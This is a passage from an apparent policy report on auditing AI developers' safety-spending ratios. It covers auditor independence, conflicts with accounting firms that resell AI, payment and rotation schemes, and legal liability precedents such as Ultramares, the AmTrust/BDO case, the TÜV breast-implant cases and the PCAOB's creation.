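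Advisers whose main fee was fixed leaned towards their clients about as much as those whose main fee depended on the price, and the difference wasn't significant. In the other experiment, advisers who had chatted with their clients beforehand weren't significantly more biased than those who never met them. Most advisers knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. In that same experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

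In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest affect professionals in practice. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them.

A bias of this size could matter for a safety spending ratio. In the example of a developer with $3 billion in R&D spending, $200 million went to dual-purpose work. If an auditor hired by the company accepted eight percentage points more of that work than an independent one, counted safety spending would be $16 million higher and the ratio would rise by about half a percentage point. A company reporting 15.2%, with a margin of only $6 million, might pass for this reason alone. The eight-point difference is only an illustration, because nobody has run the experiment with machine learning engineers and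 real projects.

The laboratory results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where changing the auditors' incentives made them much more truthful. This may be partly because the laboratory bonus was only a few dollars, but the tasks also differed. An auditor who invents a reading knows the truth and can start reporting it once there is no incentive to lie, while one who sincerely believes that a chatbot project was safety research isn't aware of any error to correct. Pooled fees and repeat checks should therefore work better against invented hours than against generous classification.

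For classification, keeping engineers from identifying with the company would help more. They could work for a regulator and judge each job without seeing its label. Ideally the developer's name would be hidden too, but with six companies, the engineers could probably identify the developer from the code.

### Accounting firms that sell AI

The large accounting firms do business with the developers they might have to check. In 2024 PwC became OpenAI's first reseller and its largest business customer at the time. In October 2025 Deloitte announced an alliance with Anthropic that would make Claude models available to about 470,000 Deloitte staff. KPMG said in 2024 that it would invest $100 million in its work with Google Cloud. Accenture, the consultancy that set up an evaluation practice with Anthropic in September 2026, also helps other businesses use Anthropic's models.

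A $5 million fee for checking safety spending is unlikely to sway audit firms with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but their partnerships with AI companies might. An audit partner who gave Anthropic an adverse opinion could expect pressure from colleagues whose sales depend on Claude.

American securities rules bar the auditor of a public company's accounts from having a direct business relationship with the company, except as an ordinary customer or by providing professional services to it. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred EY from taking on new public-company audit clients for six months because EY had audited PeopleSoft's accounts while also doing business with the company, helping to market and install its software. A firm that resold ChatGPT would probably face the same objection if it audited OpenAI after OpenAI listed on the stock market.

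Those rules might not apply to a different firm that attested only to the safety spending. The firm would still have to meet the AICPA's independence rules, but legislators who want the stricter rules to apply should write them into the law.

The AICPA is also revising its own rules to address private equity investment in accounting firms. By February 2025, at least 11 of the 30 largest American accounting firms had private equity backing, according to WICPA's *AICPA considers revising independence rules* (2025). Licensed accountants must own a majority of any firm that does attest work, as O'Bannon (2026) notes in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*. Outside investors therefore buy into a separate company, which typically does the tax and consulting work and cooperates closely with the attest firm. If the same investors owned shares in an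 AI developer, the attest firm could be checking a company that its business partners wanted to succeed.

The AICPA's ethics committee approved a draft of new rules in December 2025 and took comments until the end of April. The draft distinguishes investors who control the consulting company from those with only "significant influence" over it, and explains how each affects independence (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA proposes changes to independence guidelines related to private equity*). It also widens the definition of a "network firm", a related business that must be independent of the attest firm's audit and review clients. New York's society of accountants questioned whether the AICPA needed such a long and prescriptive document (NYCPA, *Comments on Professional Ethics Division Exposure Draft*).

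In August 2026 the AICPA's ethics committee discussed a second draft of its guidance on alternative practice structures and a new ban on attest clients investing in their own accounting firms (Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*). OpenAI's investment in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms, in December 2025 is a reason to consider such a ban. The AICPA was still asking for feedback on the revised guidance in November 2026. Under the first draft, the changes would take effect a year after adoption, so the existing rules would probably cover any attestation of safety spending before late 2027.

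### Technical auditors and access

Technical auditors have fewer products to sell than financial auditors and depend far more on any one client. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of the firm's fees. A technical auditor whose only income was equal fees from the six companies in the accord would get 16.7% from each. It would need more than $50 million in yearly revenue to keep a $5 million fee below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason, but don't propose a number.

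Donations make auditors less dependent on fees. Philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of these organisations, and METR's recent $71 million in commitments would sustain it for some time if a developer withdrew its support. But some donors also have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Outsiders would want to know about such an investment, even though the donor may care more about safety than profit and may never discuss findings with the auditors.

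The bigger problem for a donor-funded auditor is that it depends on developers for access. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and negotiate the terms of each one, sometimes without disclosing the evaluator's name. An organisation that wants to study the next model has a reason to phrase its criticism of the current one gently, even if the company never threatens it. For a spending audit, a legal right to see the job logs would remove most of this pressure, although the auditor might still want early access to models for its other research.

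### Officials who change sides

Government examiners don't need the developer's permission or money, but some have worked for AI developers before or after their government jobs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the British institute, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that.

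These moves gave the two institutes people who understood the models, but they may also make officials reluctant to offend a future employer, especially one that pays several times as much. The study of American bank ratings described earlier found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in industry. That is mildly reassuring, but the pay gap between examiners and bankers is usually smaller than the gap between officials and AI company staff.

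### Consulting bans, rotation and waiting periods

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars American auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Research on whether such consulting made audits worse is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail.

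Both studies compared companies that had chosen how much consulting to buy, so neither can establish the effect of a ban. For safety spending, banning a firm from consulting for the developer it checks would have little downside and would prevent the firm from testing labels it had designed. Banning firms from selling the developer's products to others would have a larger downside, because it could exclude most of the largest firms.

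Rotation is meant to reduce familiarity between auditors and the company they audit. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step down after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires companies to change audit firms after ten years, though some countries allow extensions.

The evidence supports changing audit partners more than changing audit firms. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The old partner perhaps expected the new one to look closely. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a company,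 and found no sign that it rose when the relationship was long. A new firm doesn't yet know where in the company's accounts to look for fraud. Under Gujarat's old system, plants changed audit firms after three years, but 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant because the plant also chose the next auditor.

Checks on safety spending would gain most of the benefit of rotation if the engineers who classify the projects were replaced every two or three years. Replacing the whole organisation would mean that a new one had to learn how the developer's logs, labels and clusters work. Because only a handful of organisations are capable of the work, the first would soon return anyway.

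A waiting period, or cooling-off period, keeps someone from moving straight between an auditor and the company it checks. In the United States, members of an audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client, and senior bank examiners face a similar one-year wait before joining a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and their auditors.

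AI changes so fast that an engineer who spends a two-year waiting period away from developers may no longer know their methods. Engineers may also refuse auditing jobs that limit where they can work later. Paying people while they wait would help. If four of a government office's sixteen engineers left each year, and each received a year's salary of $500,000 for not joining a company they had examined, the cost would be $2 million a year.

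A weaker option is to allow ties and publish them. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and shareholdings, which would be cheap and would let outsiders object. But in laboratory experiments, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

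Most of these remedies leave the developer in charge of hiring the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check may end up rubber-stamping claims, and list several other possible sources of money:

- insurers that cover the developer;
- a fund run by a regulator;
- businesses that use the models in high-risk fields;
- a levy on the whole industry.

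They favour looking most closely at insurers and regulators. An insurer makes sense for safety in general because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. It has less reason to care about a spending ratio, since a developer can miss the minimum without causing a claim. Customers mainly want to know whether the model works. A regulator's fund or an industry levy therefore seems the better fit, and neither would need to be large, since six audits a year at $5 million each would cost $30 million.

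Pooling the money isn't enough if the company can still pick its auditor, because a lenient auditor would keep getting work. If a regulator picked instead, the auditor would depend on the government, and might go easy on a company the government wants to attract or be harsh on one it dislikes. Gujarat dealt with this by choosing auditors at random, and a similar requirement could go in the FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts of interest.

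A random draw needs enough eligible auditors. Suppose five organisations can do the work, but two have business deals with the developer, one has the developer's former head of safety research on its audit team, and one has just finished a three-year term. That leaves one candidate. Letting the third organisation replace that team member would add a second, at far less risk than readmitting the two with deals. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's books take time to learn, an arrangement that would suit audits of AI developers.

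Random assignment would also be most useful when combined with repeat checks. In the earlier sampling example, the auditor examined about 250 computing jobs at two hours each. A second team repeating 20% of them would need about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one engineer.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. Several of them work for organisations that would do the audits, so they have an interest in the outcome. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Under the White House accord, the six companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors, and each will choose its own.

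## Liability for a wrong attestation

An auditor that the developer picks and pays might still be careful if a false report could cost it more than it earns from the client. The potential cost depends mainly on how the report came to be wrong and who can sue over it.

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in R&D spending put $240 million, or 8%, into safety. The auditor's report says $600 million, or 20%, and the legal minimum is 15%. The other $360 million went to product work. The auditor could have reached the wrong figure in four ways:

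- An honest error of judgement: two engineers read the code and the memos, weighed the evidence, and accepted the $360 million for reasons that other competent engineers would take seriously.
- Negligence: the auditor never compared the job logs with the number of chips the company owned, although any careful auditor would have.
- Recklessness: the auditor saw release notes showing that the largest "safety" projects were product launches, and signed without asking about them.
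- Fraud: the auditor knew that the ratio was 8% and wrote 20%.

Auditors are usually not liable for honest errors, because professionals owe their clients reasonable care, not a correct answer. Negligence in classifying projects would be hard to prove, since the plaintiff would need experts to testify that no competent engineer could have accepted the classification. Proving that an auditor skipped a check is much easier. Auditors can also face professional discipline or lose their licence even when nobody can sue.

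### Who relied on the report

Suppose that a hospital buys the developer's model to check drug doses, and the model makes mistakes that injure patients. The hospital may have chosen the model partly because of the report, but the patients have never heard of it. A bank relied on the report most directly, by lending the developer $500 million at a reduced interest rate because the ratio was above 15%. The law on auditors' negligence is mostly about reliance, and the injured patients relied on the report least.

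American courts have been wary of such claims since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent and had invented more than $700,000 in receivables. Ultramares lent the company money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because the auditors had no contract with Ultramares, or anything close to one. Judge Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed a new trial for fraud, and held that a jury could infer fraud from carelessness so gross that it suggested the auditors didn't believe their own certificate.

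Many states now follow a somewhat wider rule in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law from 1977. Someone who carelessly supplies false information for business use is liable to the limited group of people it was meant for, if they lose money by relying on it in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. The auditor needn't know their names. If a law requires someone to provide the information, liability extends to everyone the law was meant to protect, in the transactions it was meant to cover.

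California adopted much of this in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Arthur Young had given a clean opinion on the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which showed a small profit. An expert witness for the investors said the company had lost about $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and recent investors sued the auditor. The jury found that Arthur Young had been negligent and awarded $4.3 million, but rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation. The state's supreme court threw out the award and held that only the client could sue for general negligence in an audit. Outsiders could sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor had meant to influence them. The court reasoned that the company controls its own accounts, that investors can do their own checks, and that wider liability might make audits scarcer without making them better.

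In the British case *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even though it already owned shares when it made its bid. The Lords reasoned that the law required audits so that shareholders as a body could hold the directors to account, not so that individual shareholders could decide whether to buy more shares.

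The table applies each rule to the false 20%, assuming that the auditor was negligent but didn't commit fraud.

| Rule | The bank | The hospital | The injured patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Only if the auditor had a relationship with the bank close to a contract | No | No |
| Section 552 | Yes, if the auditor knew that the report was for lenders | For financial losses, if the report was meant for customers | No |
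| *Bily* | As under section 552, but only for misrepresentation | As under section 552, but only for misrepresentation | No |
| *Caparo* | Only if the auditor knew that the report was for this kind of loan | Only if the auditor knew that customers would choose a model by it | Very unlikely |

These cases all concerned lost money. American courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury, and section 311 of the same Restatement covers people injured because someone else acted on carelessly given information that put them in danger. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. The patients might bring a similar claim if the hospital had chosen the model because of the report. But the seal was about the shoes, whereas a spending report contains no claim that any model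 is safe, so a court could easily find that the hospital had been unreasonable to rely on it.

The developer could also sue, since it hired the auditor. *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* (2021) shows what losses such a claim might cover in Britain. Grant Thornton had wrongly told the society that it could use hedge accounting, which limited the effect of swings in the value of its interest-rate contracts on its accounts. When the mistake emerged in 2013, the society lacked the capital its regulator required, and closed the contracts at a cost of more than £32 million. The Supreme Court held Grant Thornton liable for this loss because its advice was meant to tell the society whether it could hold the contracts without needing that capital. The court halved the damages because the society had also been negligent.

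An auditor who wrongly assured an honest developer that its chatbot projects counted as safety work would be in a similar position. The developer was $210 million short of its 15% minimum. It couldn't recover the $210 million from the auditor, because it should have spent that money anyway, but it might recover the extra cost of making up the shortfall in a hurry. If it had to compensate the hospital's patients, it probably couldn't recover that money from the auditor, because the report's purpose was to measure spending. A developer that had faked its own records would have a much weaker claim.

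### Investors' claims

Investors have a better chance of a successful claim than lenders or patients do, at least once a developer sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over false statements in a registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares. They can sue an accountant, an engineer or anyone else whose profession gives authority to a statement, if that person agreed to be named as having certified part of the filing. A technical auditor would probably be covered.

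Under section 11, investors don't have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the report. The auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated with reasonable care. If a developer sold 100 million shares and the price fell by $10 when the true ratio came out, investors would have lost $1 billion, or 200 times a $5 million audit fee. A cautious auditor would therefore refuse to let the developer include the report in the filing.

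Rule 10b-5, the general American rule against securities fraud, also covers reports that a company posts only on its website. It is harder to use because investors have to show intent to deceive, or recklessness so extreme that the danger of misleading them was known or obvious. When a company's shares trade on a large, active market, courts generally presume that investors relied on the company's public statements through the share price.

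A safety spending ratio would also have to matter to a reasonable investor. A ratio of 8% might well matter if missing the minimum led to a large fine or delayed the next model. If the minimum were only a voluntary pledge, the developer's lawyers could argue that investors care about revenue and had no reason to look at the ratio.

### BDO's audit of AmTrust

Courts have recently had to decide whether investors can also sue over what an auditor wrote about its own work. AmTrust, an American insurer, restated five years of results in April 2017 because it had counted too much income from extended warranties at the time of sale and recorded staff bonuses in the wrong year. The errors had inflated its 2015 net income by nearly 12%.

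AmTrust's auditor, BDO, stated in its opinion on the 2013 accounts that it had followed PCAOB standards. The investors allege that BDO's partners signed the opinion before their team had finished the audit, and signed some of the working papers without reading them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2017 that BDO staff had loaded unfinished documents into the firm's software to get the right time stamp and completed some of the work later. AmTrust's share price fell after the report.

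A district court dismissed the claims. In August 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of the claims against BDO because it considered the statement about PCAOB standards too generic to matter to investors. According to *Audit Reports Matter After All*, by the investors' lawyers at Robbins Geller, the investors asked for a rehearing and the Securities and Exchange Commission supported them.

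On 31 October 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit changed its earlier decision in *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024). In its amended opinion, the court reasoned that BDO couldn't have issued a clean audit opinion without the sentence about PCAOB standards, and that leaving the sentence out would have warned investors of possible problems in the accounts. The investors therefore didn't need to link BDO's false statement to any particular error in AmTrust's figures. BDO's staff had finished the work afterwards and concluded that the audit opinion could stand, but this didn't help BDO because they never corrected the paperwork to show when they had done it.

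The same judges dismissed the fraud claims against AmTrust and its executives because they thought the mistakes more likely came from negligence or changes in accounting rules. The fraud claim against BDO, which had allegedly lied about checking the accounts, survived. The section 11 claim against BDO, for which negligence would have been enough, failed only because the investors' lawyers had put their argument in a footnote.

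The Supreme Court refused to hear BDO's appeal on 6 October 2025 (King & Spalding's *Supreme Court Denies Audit Firm's Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2025). No court has yet found BDO liable, since the Second Circuit decided only that the investors' allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* notes that the ruling makes early dismissal harder but sets no fixed rule on when such a statement matters. In August 2026 the investors won permission to sue BDO as a class (Law360's *AmTrust Investors Get Class Cert. Over Flawed BDO Audits*). According to Kessler Topaz's *AmTrust Financial Services, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, other defendants had agreed to a $19 million settlement, which the court provisionally approved in June, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in the case against the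 rest.

An auditor that misses a client's fraud is in a different position from one that conceals its own shortcuts. In March 2026 a New York court dismissed claims that EY firms had known, or recklessly failed to know, that the oil storage company Brooge was recording sham payments (King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Grants EY Member Firms' Motion to Dismiss* (2026)).

The BDO ruling is useful for safety spending because an auditor's account of its own work is either true or false, even when the classification has no definite answer. If an auditor reports that two engineers read the code behind all 400 sampled chip-hours, but they read it for only 150, the report is false whatever the true ratio is. A law could require auditors to state how many jobs they examined, who examined them, and how often the engineers disagreed. Investors could then test those statements in court,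 though they would still need to show that the statements affected the share price.

### Injured people against a certifier

The closest precedent for the hospital's patients is the lawsuits that women brought against the German certification company TÜV Rheinland over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV was PIP's "notified body", the private organisation that had to approve PIP's quality system and the implants' design before PIP could put the European CE mark on them. From October 2002 PIP secretly filled many of the implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. French inspectors found out in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation within weeks, which left TÜV as the obvious company to sue.

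Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never looked at PIP's business records. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a certifier has to do. The court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if evidence suggests that a product may break the rules, they must take all the steps needed to find out. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, though national law decides whether patients can claim damages.

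Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had ignored a warning sign. In a later case brought by a health insurer, the court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable. French courts had more evidence about what TÜV had seen, and issued conflicting rulings.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women |
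| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | 2013 judgment overturned; TÜV not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling quashed; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | In other cases, TÜV liable; provisional €3,000 each for 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | In the case from 2013, TÜV liable for September 2006 to April 2010 only; provisional €3,000 to €6,000 each |
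| February 2023 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Average of €16,555 each for 13 women |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV's fault confirmed in the Aix cases from 2021; compensation sent to Lyon |

DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* describes the early awards. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) covers the 2018 ruling, and Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) covers the awards to the 13 women. In Paris, the date limit affected several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in the case (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

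TÜV lost in Aix because its auditors, who said they had checked PIP's purchasing department, failed to compare its gel purchases with its implant production. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the records but left the entries for the approved gel, which showed that it bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. The Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that this was an obvious anomaly that warranted a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. A phone call to the supplier would also have exposed it.

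The Cour de cassation sent the compensation ruling back for reconsideration because the Aix court had contradicted itself. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing gel at an audit in November 2004. French courts have since confirmed in other PIP cases that a certifier can be liable (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026)). TÜV still regards itself as a victim, with some justification, since criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that TÜV's job was to check PIP's procedures, not its products.

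Auditors of safety spending could similarly compare the hours in the job logs with the hours the developer's chips could have run. An auditor who saw that the logged hours were impossibly high and asked no questions would be in much the same position as TÜV. But this comparison would not expose a chatbot project that a convincing memo presented as safety work.

Women also had to prove that their implants were among those TÜV had certified. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence turned away 6,205 women whose documents didn't prove this. Otherwise, the link between the certificate and the implants was fairly direct, because PIP needed the CE mark to sell them and TÜV could have withdrawn its certificate.

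A spending report does not authorize the release of a model, so the hospital's patients would have to show what would have happened if the developer had spent the missing $360 million on safety. Courts normally require the person suing to show that the fault more likely than not caused the injury, so the patients would lose unless the extra spending would have cut the risk of such an accident by more than half. If it would have lowered the risk only from 10% to 8%, for example, four out of five such accidents would have happened anyway. Nobody can currently estimate with any confidence how much extra spending on AI safety research would reduce such a risk.

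Legislators could make the auditor's position more like TÜV's by forbidding developers to release a new model without a clean spending report and by stating in law that the report is meant to protect the public. This would settle the report's purpose and strengthen the link between a wrong report and the harm. The patients would still have to show what the missing spending would have achieved.

### Suing the government

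If a government examiner had approved the 20%, the patients, the hospital and the bank would probably get no compensation. American citizens can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve judgement based on public policy.

The Supreme Court read this exception broadly in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which concerned one of the Texas thrifts that the Dallas office supervised. Regulators had persuaded Thomas Gaubert, its chairman and largest shareholder, to step aside. They then took a large part in running the business, recommending new managers, advising on day-to-day matters and intervening in a pay dispute. The thrift failed, and Gaubert sought $100 million for his lost shares and a forfeited guarantee. The court held that the exception protected even routine management decisions if they could be based on banking policy. It would very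 likely also protect an examiner's decision about which projects to investigate or how strictly to read "safety".

The protection does not apply where officials have no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine said that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test results that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. If a law ordered examiners to compare a developer's job logs with its chip purchases and they never did, the government could therefore be liable. But another exception bars claims based on misrepresentation, and in 1961 the court applied it to home buyers who had relied on a careless government appraisal. A bank that relied on an examiner's false report would face the same obstacle.

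This is a weakness of public examination, though it matters less than it would for a private auditor because examiners don't earn more by keeping a developer happy. Their employer can also publish and correct its mistakes without admitting anything a plaintiff could use.

### What leniency costs the auditor

For private auditors, the argument for liability is that it makes leniency a bad bargain. An auditor who thinks only about money will be careful if

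gain from leniency < chance of discovery × chance of a successful claim × amount the auditor pays

Suppose a lenient auditor keeps a client for five more years. At a yearly fee of $5 million and a 20% profit margin, it earns an extra $5 million in profit. It also saves $1 million by checking less, for a total gain of $6 million. The numbers in the table are invented, but they illustrate which factors matter.

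| Situation | Chance of discovery | Chance of a successful claim | Auditor pays | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat checks | 10% | 30% | $100 million | $3 million |
| Repeat checks by a second team | 40% | 30% | $100 million | $12 million |
| Repeat checks, but only the developer can sue | 40% | 1% | $100 million | $0.4 million |
| Repeat checks, with liability capped at five times the fee | 40% | 30% | $25 million | $3 million |
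| Repeat checks, with an insurer paying everything above $10 million | 40% | 30% | $10 million | $1.2 million |

Leniency is unprofitable only in the second situation. The negligence cases above would lead to roughly the third situation for a private developer with no lenders or investors who relied on the report, since the developer has little reason to complain if the auditor inflates its ratio.

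The calculation leaves out the auditor's reputation, which can be worth far more than any court judgment against it. It also assumes that the auditor knows it is being lenient. Liability, like pooled fees and repeat checks, should therefore work better against skipped checks and false statements than against generous classification.

### Caps, insurance and safe harbours

One objection to making auditors pay for all the harm that follows from a false report is that few would take the job. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990, and its partners put much of the blame on the cost of lawsuits. Technical auditors have far less money than a large accounting firm. Even the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced would cover only a small part of the $1 billion loss in the share-price example. A small organisation also can't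 lose more than it owns, so raising its liability beyond that point frightens it without making it more careful.

Auditors can also protect themselves by committing to very little in their reports. After a Scottish court ruled in 2002 that a bank might be able to sue a borrower's auditors, British firms began adding a paragraph to their reports that denied responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders. An auditor of safety spending could do the same, or offer only agreed-upon procedures. In the AmTrust case, BDO argued in effect that the standard wording of an audit report was too general for anyone to rely on. Had that defence succeeded, auditors would have had a reason to keep their reports vague.

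Germany caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million for a listed company, up from €4 million before the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. In the example above, a cap would have to be at least $50 million, or ten times the fee, to keep leniency unprofitable with repeat checks, and at least $200 million without them. A legislature that wants a low cap should therefore pay for more checking.

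Some evidence suggests that auditors behave differently when they face less liability. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue them for securities fraud and limited most defendants to paying their own share of investors' losses. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that, among companies that went bankrupt, auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble after the change than before it. Other things also changed in those years, so the law may not be the whole explanation.

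Insurance lets injured or cheated people collect from a small auditor, which is presumably why EU law required certifiers such as TÜV to carry it. The Court of Justice held that this requirement doesn't in itself give patients a right to compensation. Insurance also weakens the penalty, as the last row of the table shows, unless the insurer charges careless auditors more or refuses to cover them. Insurers know how to do this for accountants because accountants have a long record of claims. Auditors of AI spending have no such record, so their first policies will probably be expensive or full of exclusions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, so that companies know what their policies cover.

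Brundage and colleagues also recommend "targeted safe harbors", rules that would protect good-faith safety research and auditing from liability under set conditions. They warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. To qualify, an auditor would have to follow established best practice, but none exists for safety spending. If auditors wrote the standard themselves, they could make it easy to meet. A safe harbour that required only a complete file would have protected an auditor who approved the chatbot researcher's $5 million without looking at the experiments.

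A better version would protect engineers from lawsuits over honest disagreement about questions with no definite answer, but keep them liable for checks that have one. An auditor could keep the protection for its classifications if two engineers had independently read the code, the report gave their rate of disagreement, and the file recorded their reasons. It would lose the protection if it skipped a required comparison of records, ignored an obvious anomaly as TÜV did, or misdescribed its own work.

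The law could also replace private claims with a fixed penalty that a regulator collects. The regulator would have to prove only that the auditor had been negligent. It wouldn't have to find anyone who had relied on the report or prove that the missing spending caused an accident. If this raised the chance of a successful claim from 30% to 80%, a penalty of about $19 million would be enough to outweigh the $6 million gain, and an insurer could plausibly cover part of it. The hospital's patients would get none of that money. Their claim would be against the developer, which built the model and decided to sell it.

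## The PCAOB and what its inspections achieved

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors of American public companies since 2003, replacing a system in which accounting firms reviewed each other. An inspector who reads auditors' files every year can catch a careless auditor before anyone loses money, whereas people can sue only after they have lost money and can prove why.

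### When accounting firms reviewed each other

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Weeks earlier, it had admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, largely through partnerships it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

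Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house experts on accounting standards, objected to several of Enron's transactions. Andersen took him off its Enron work after Enron complained. In June 2026, Logothetis described the usual diagnosis in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, saying that Andersen's local offices had become so independent that its leaders could no longer make sure the right accounting answer prevailed.

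Andersen also audited the telephone company WorldCom, which announced in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. Most of these expenses were fees paid to other companies for carrying its calls. The payments were real, but WorldCom had put them under the wrong heading. A developer could inflate its safety spending in the same way. WorldCom's own internal auditors found the problem.

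Since the late 1970s, large accounting firms had hired each other every three years to review their quality controls. Deloitte did Andersen's last review and passed the firm. The result came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. None of the largest firms had ever failed a review, perhaps because each reviewer knew a rival would soon be reviewing it.

The Public Oversight Board, a panel funded by the accountants' own professional body, oversaw the reviews. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for special reviews of auditors' independence that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted. The panel voted to disband in January 2002.

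### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, with only three votes against it in the two houses combined.

| | Before 2002 | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can audit public companies | Any firm with a state licence | Only firms registered with the PCAOB |
| Who writes the auditing standards | The profession | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Who checks the firms | Another firm, every three years | PCAOB staff, every year for firms with more than 100 public companies as clients, and at least every three years for the rest |
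| Who disciplines auditors | The SEC, state boards and the profession | The PCAOB as well, with fines, suspensions and bans |
| Who pays for oversight | Accounting firms | Public companies and, since 2010, brokers, through a levy |

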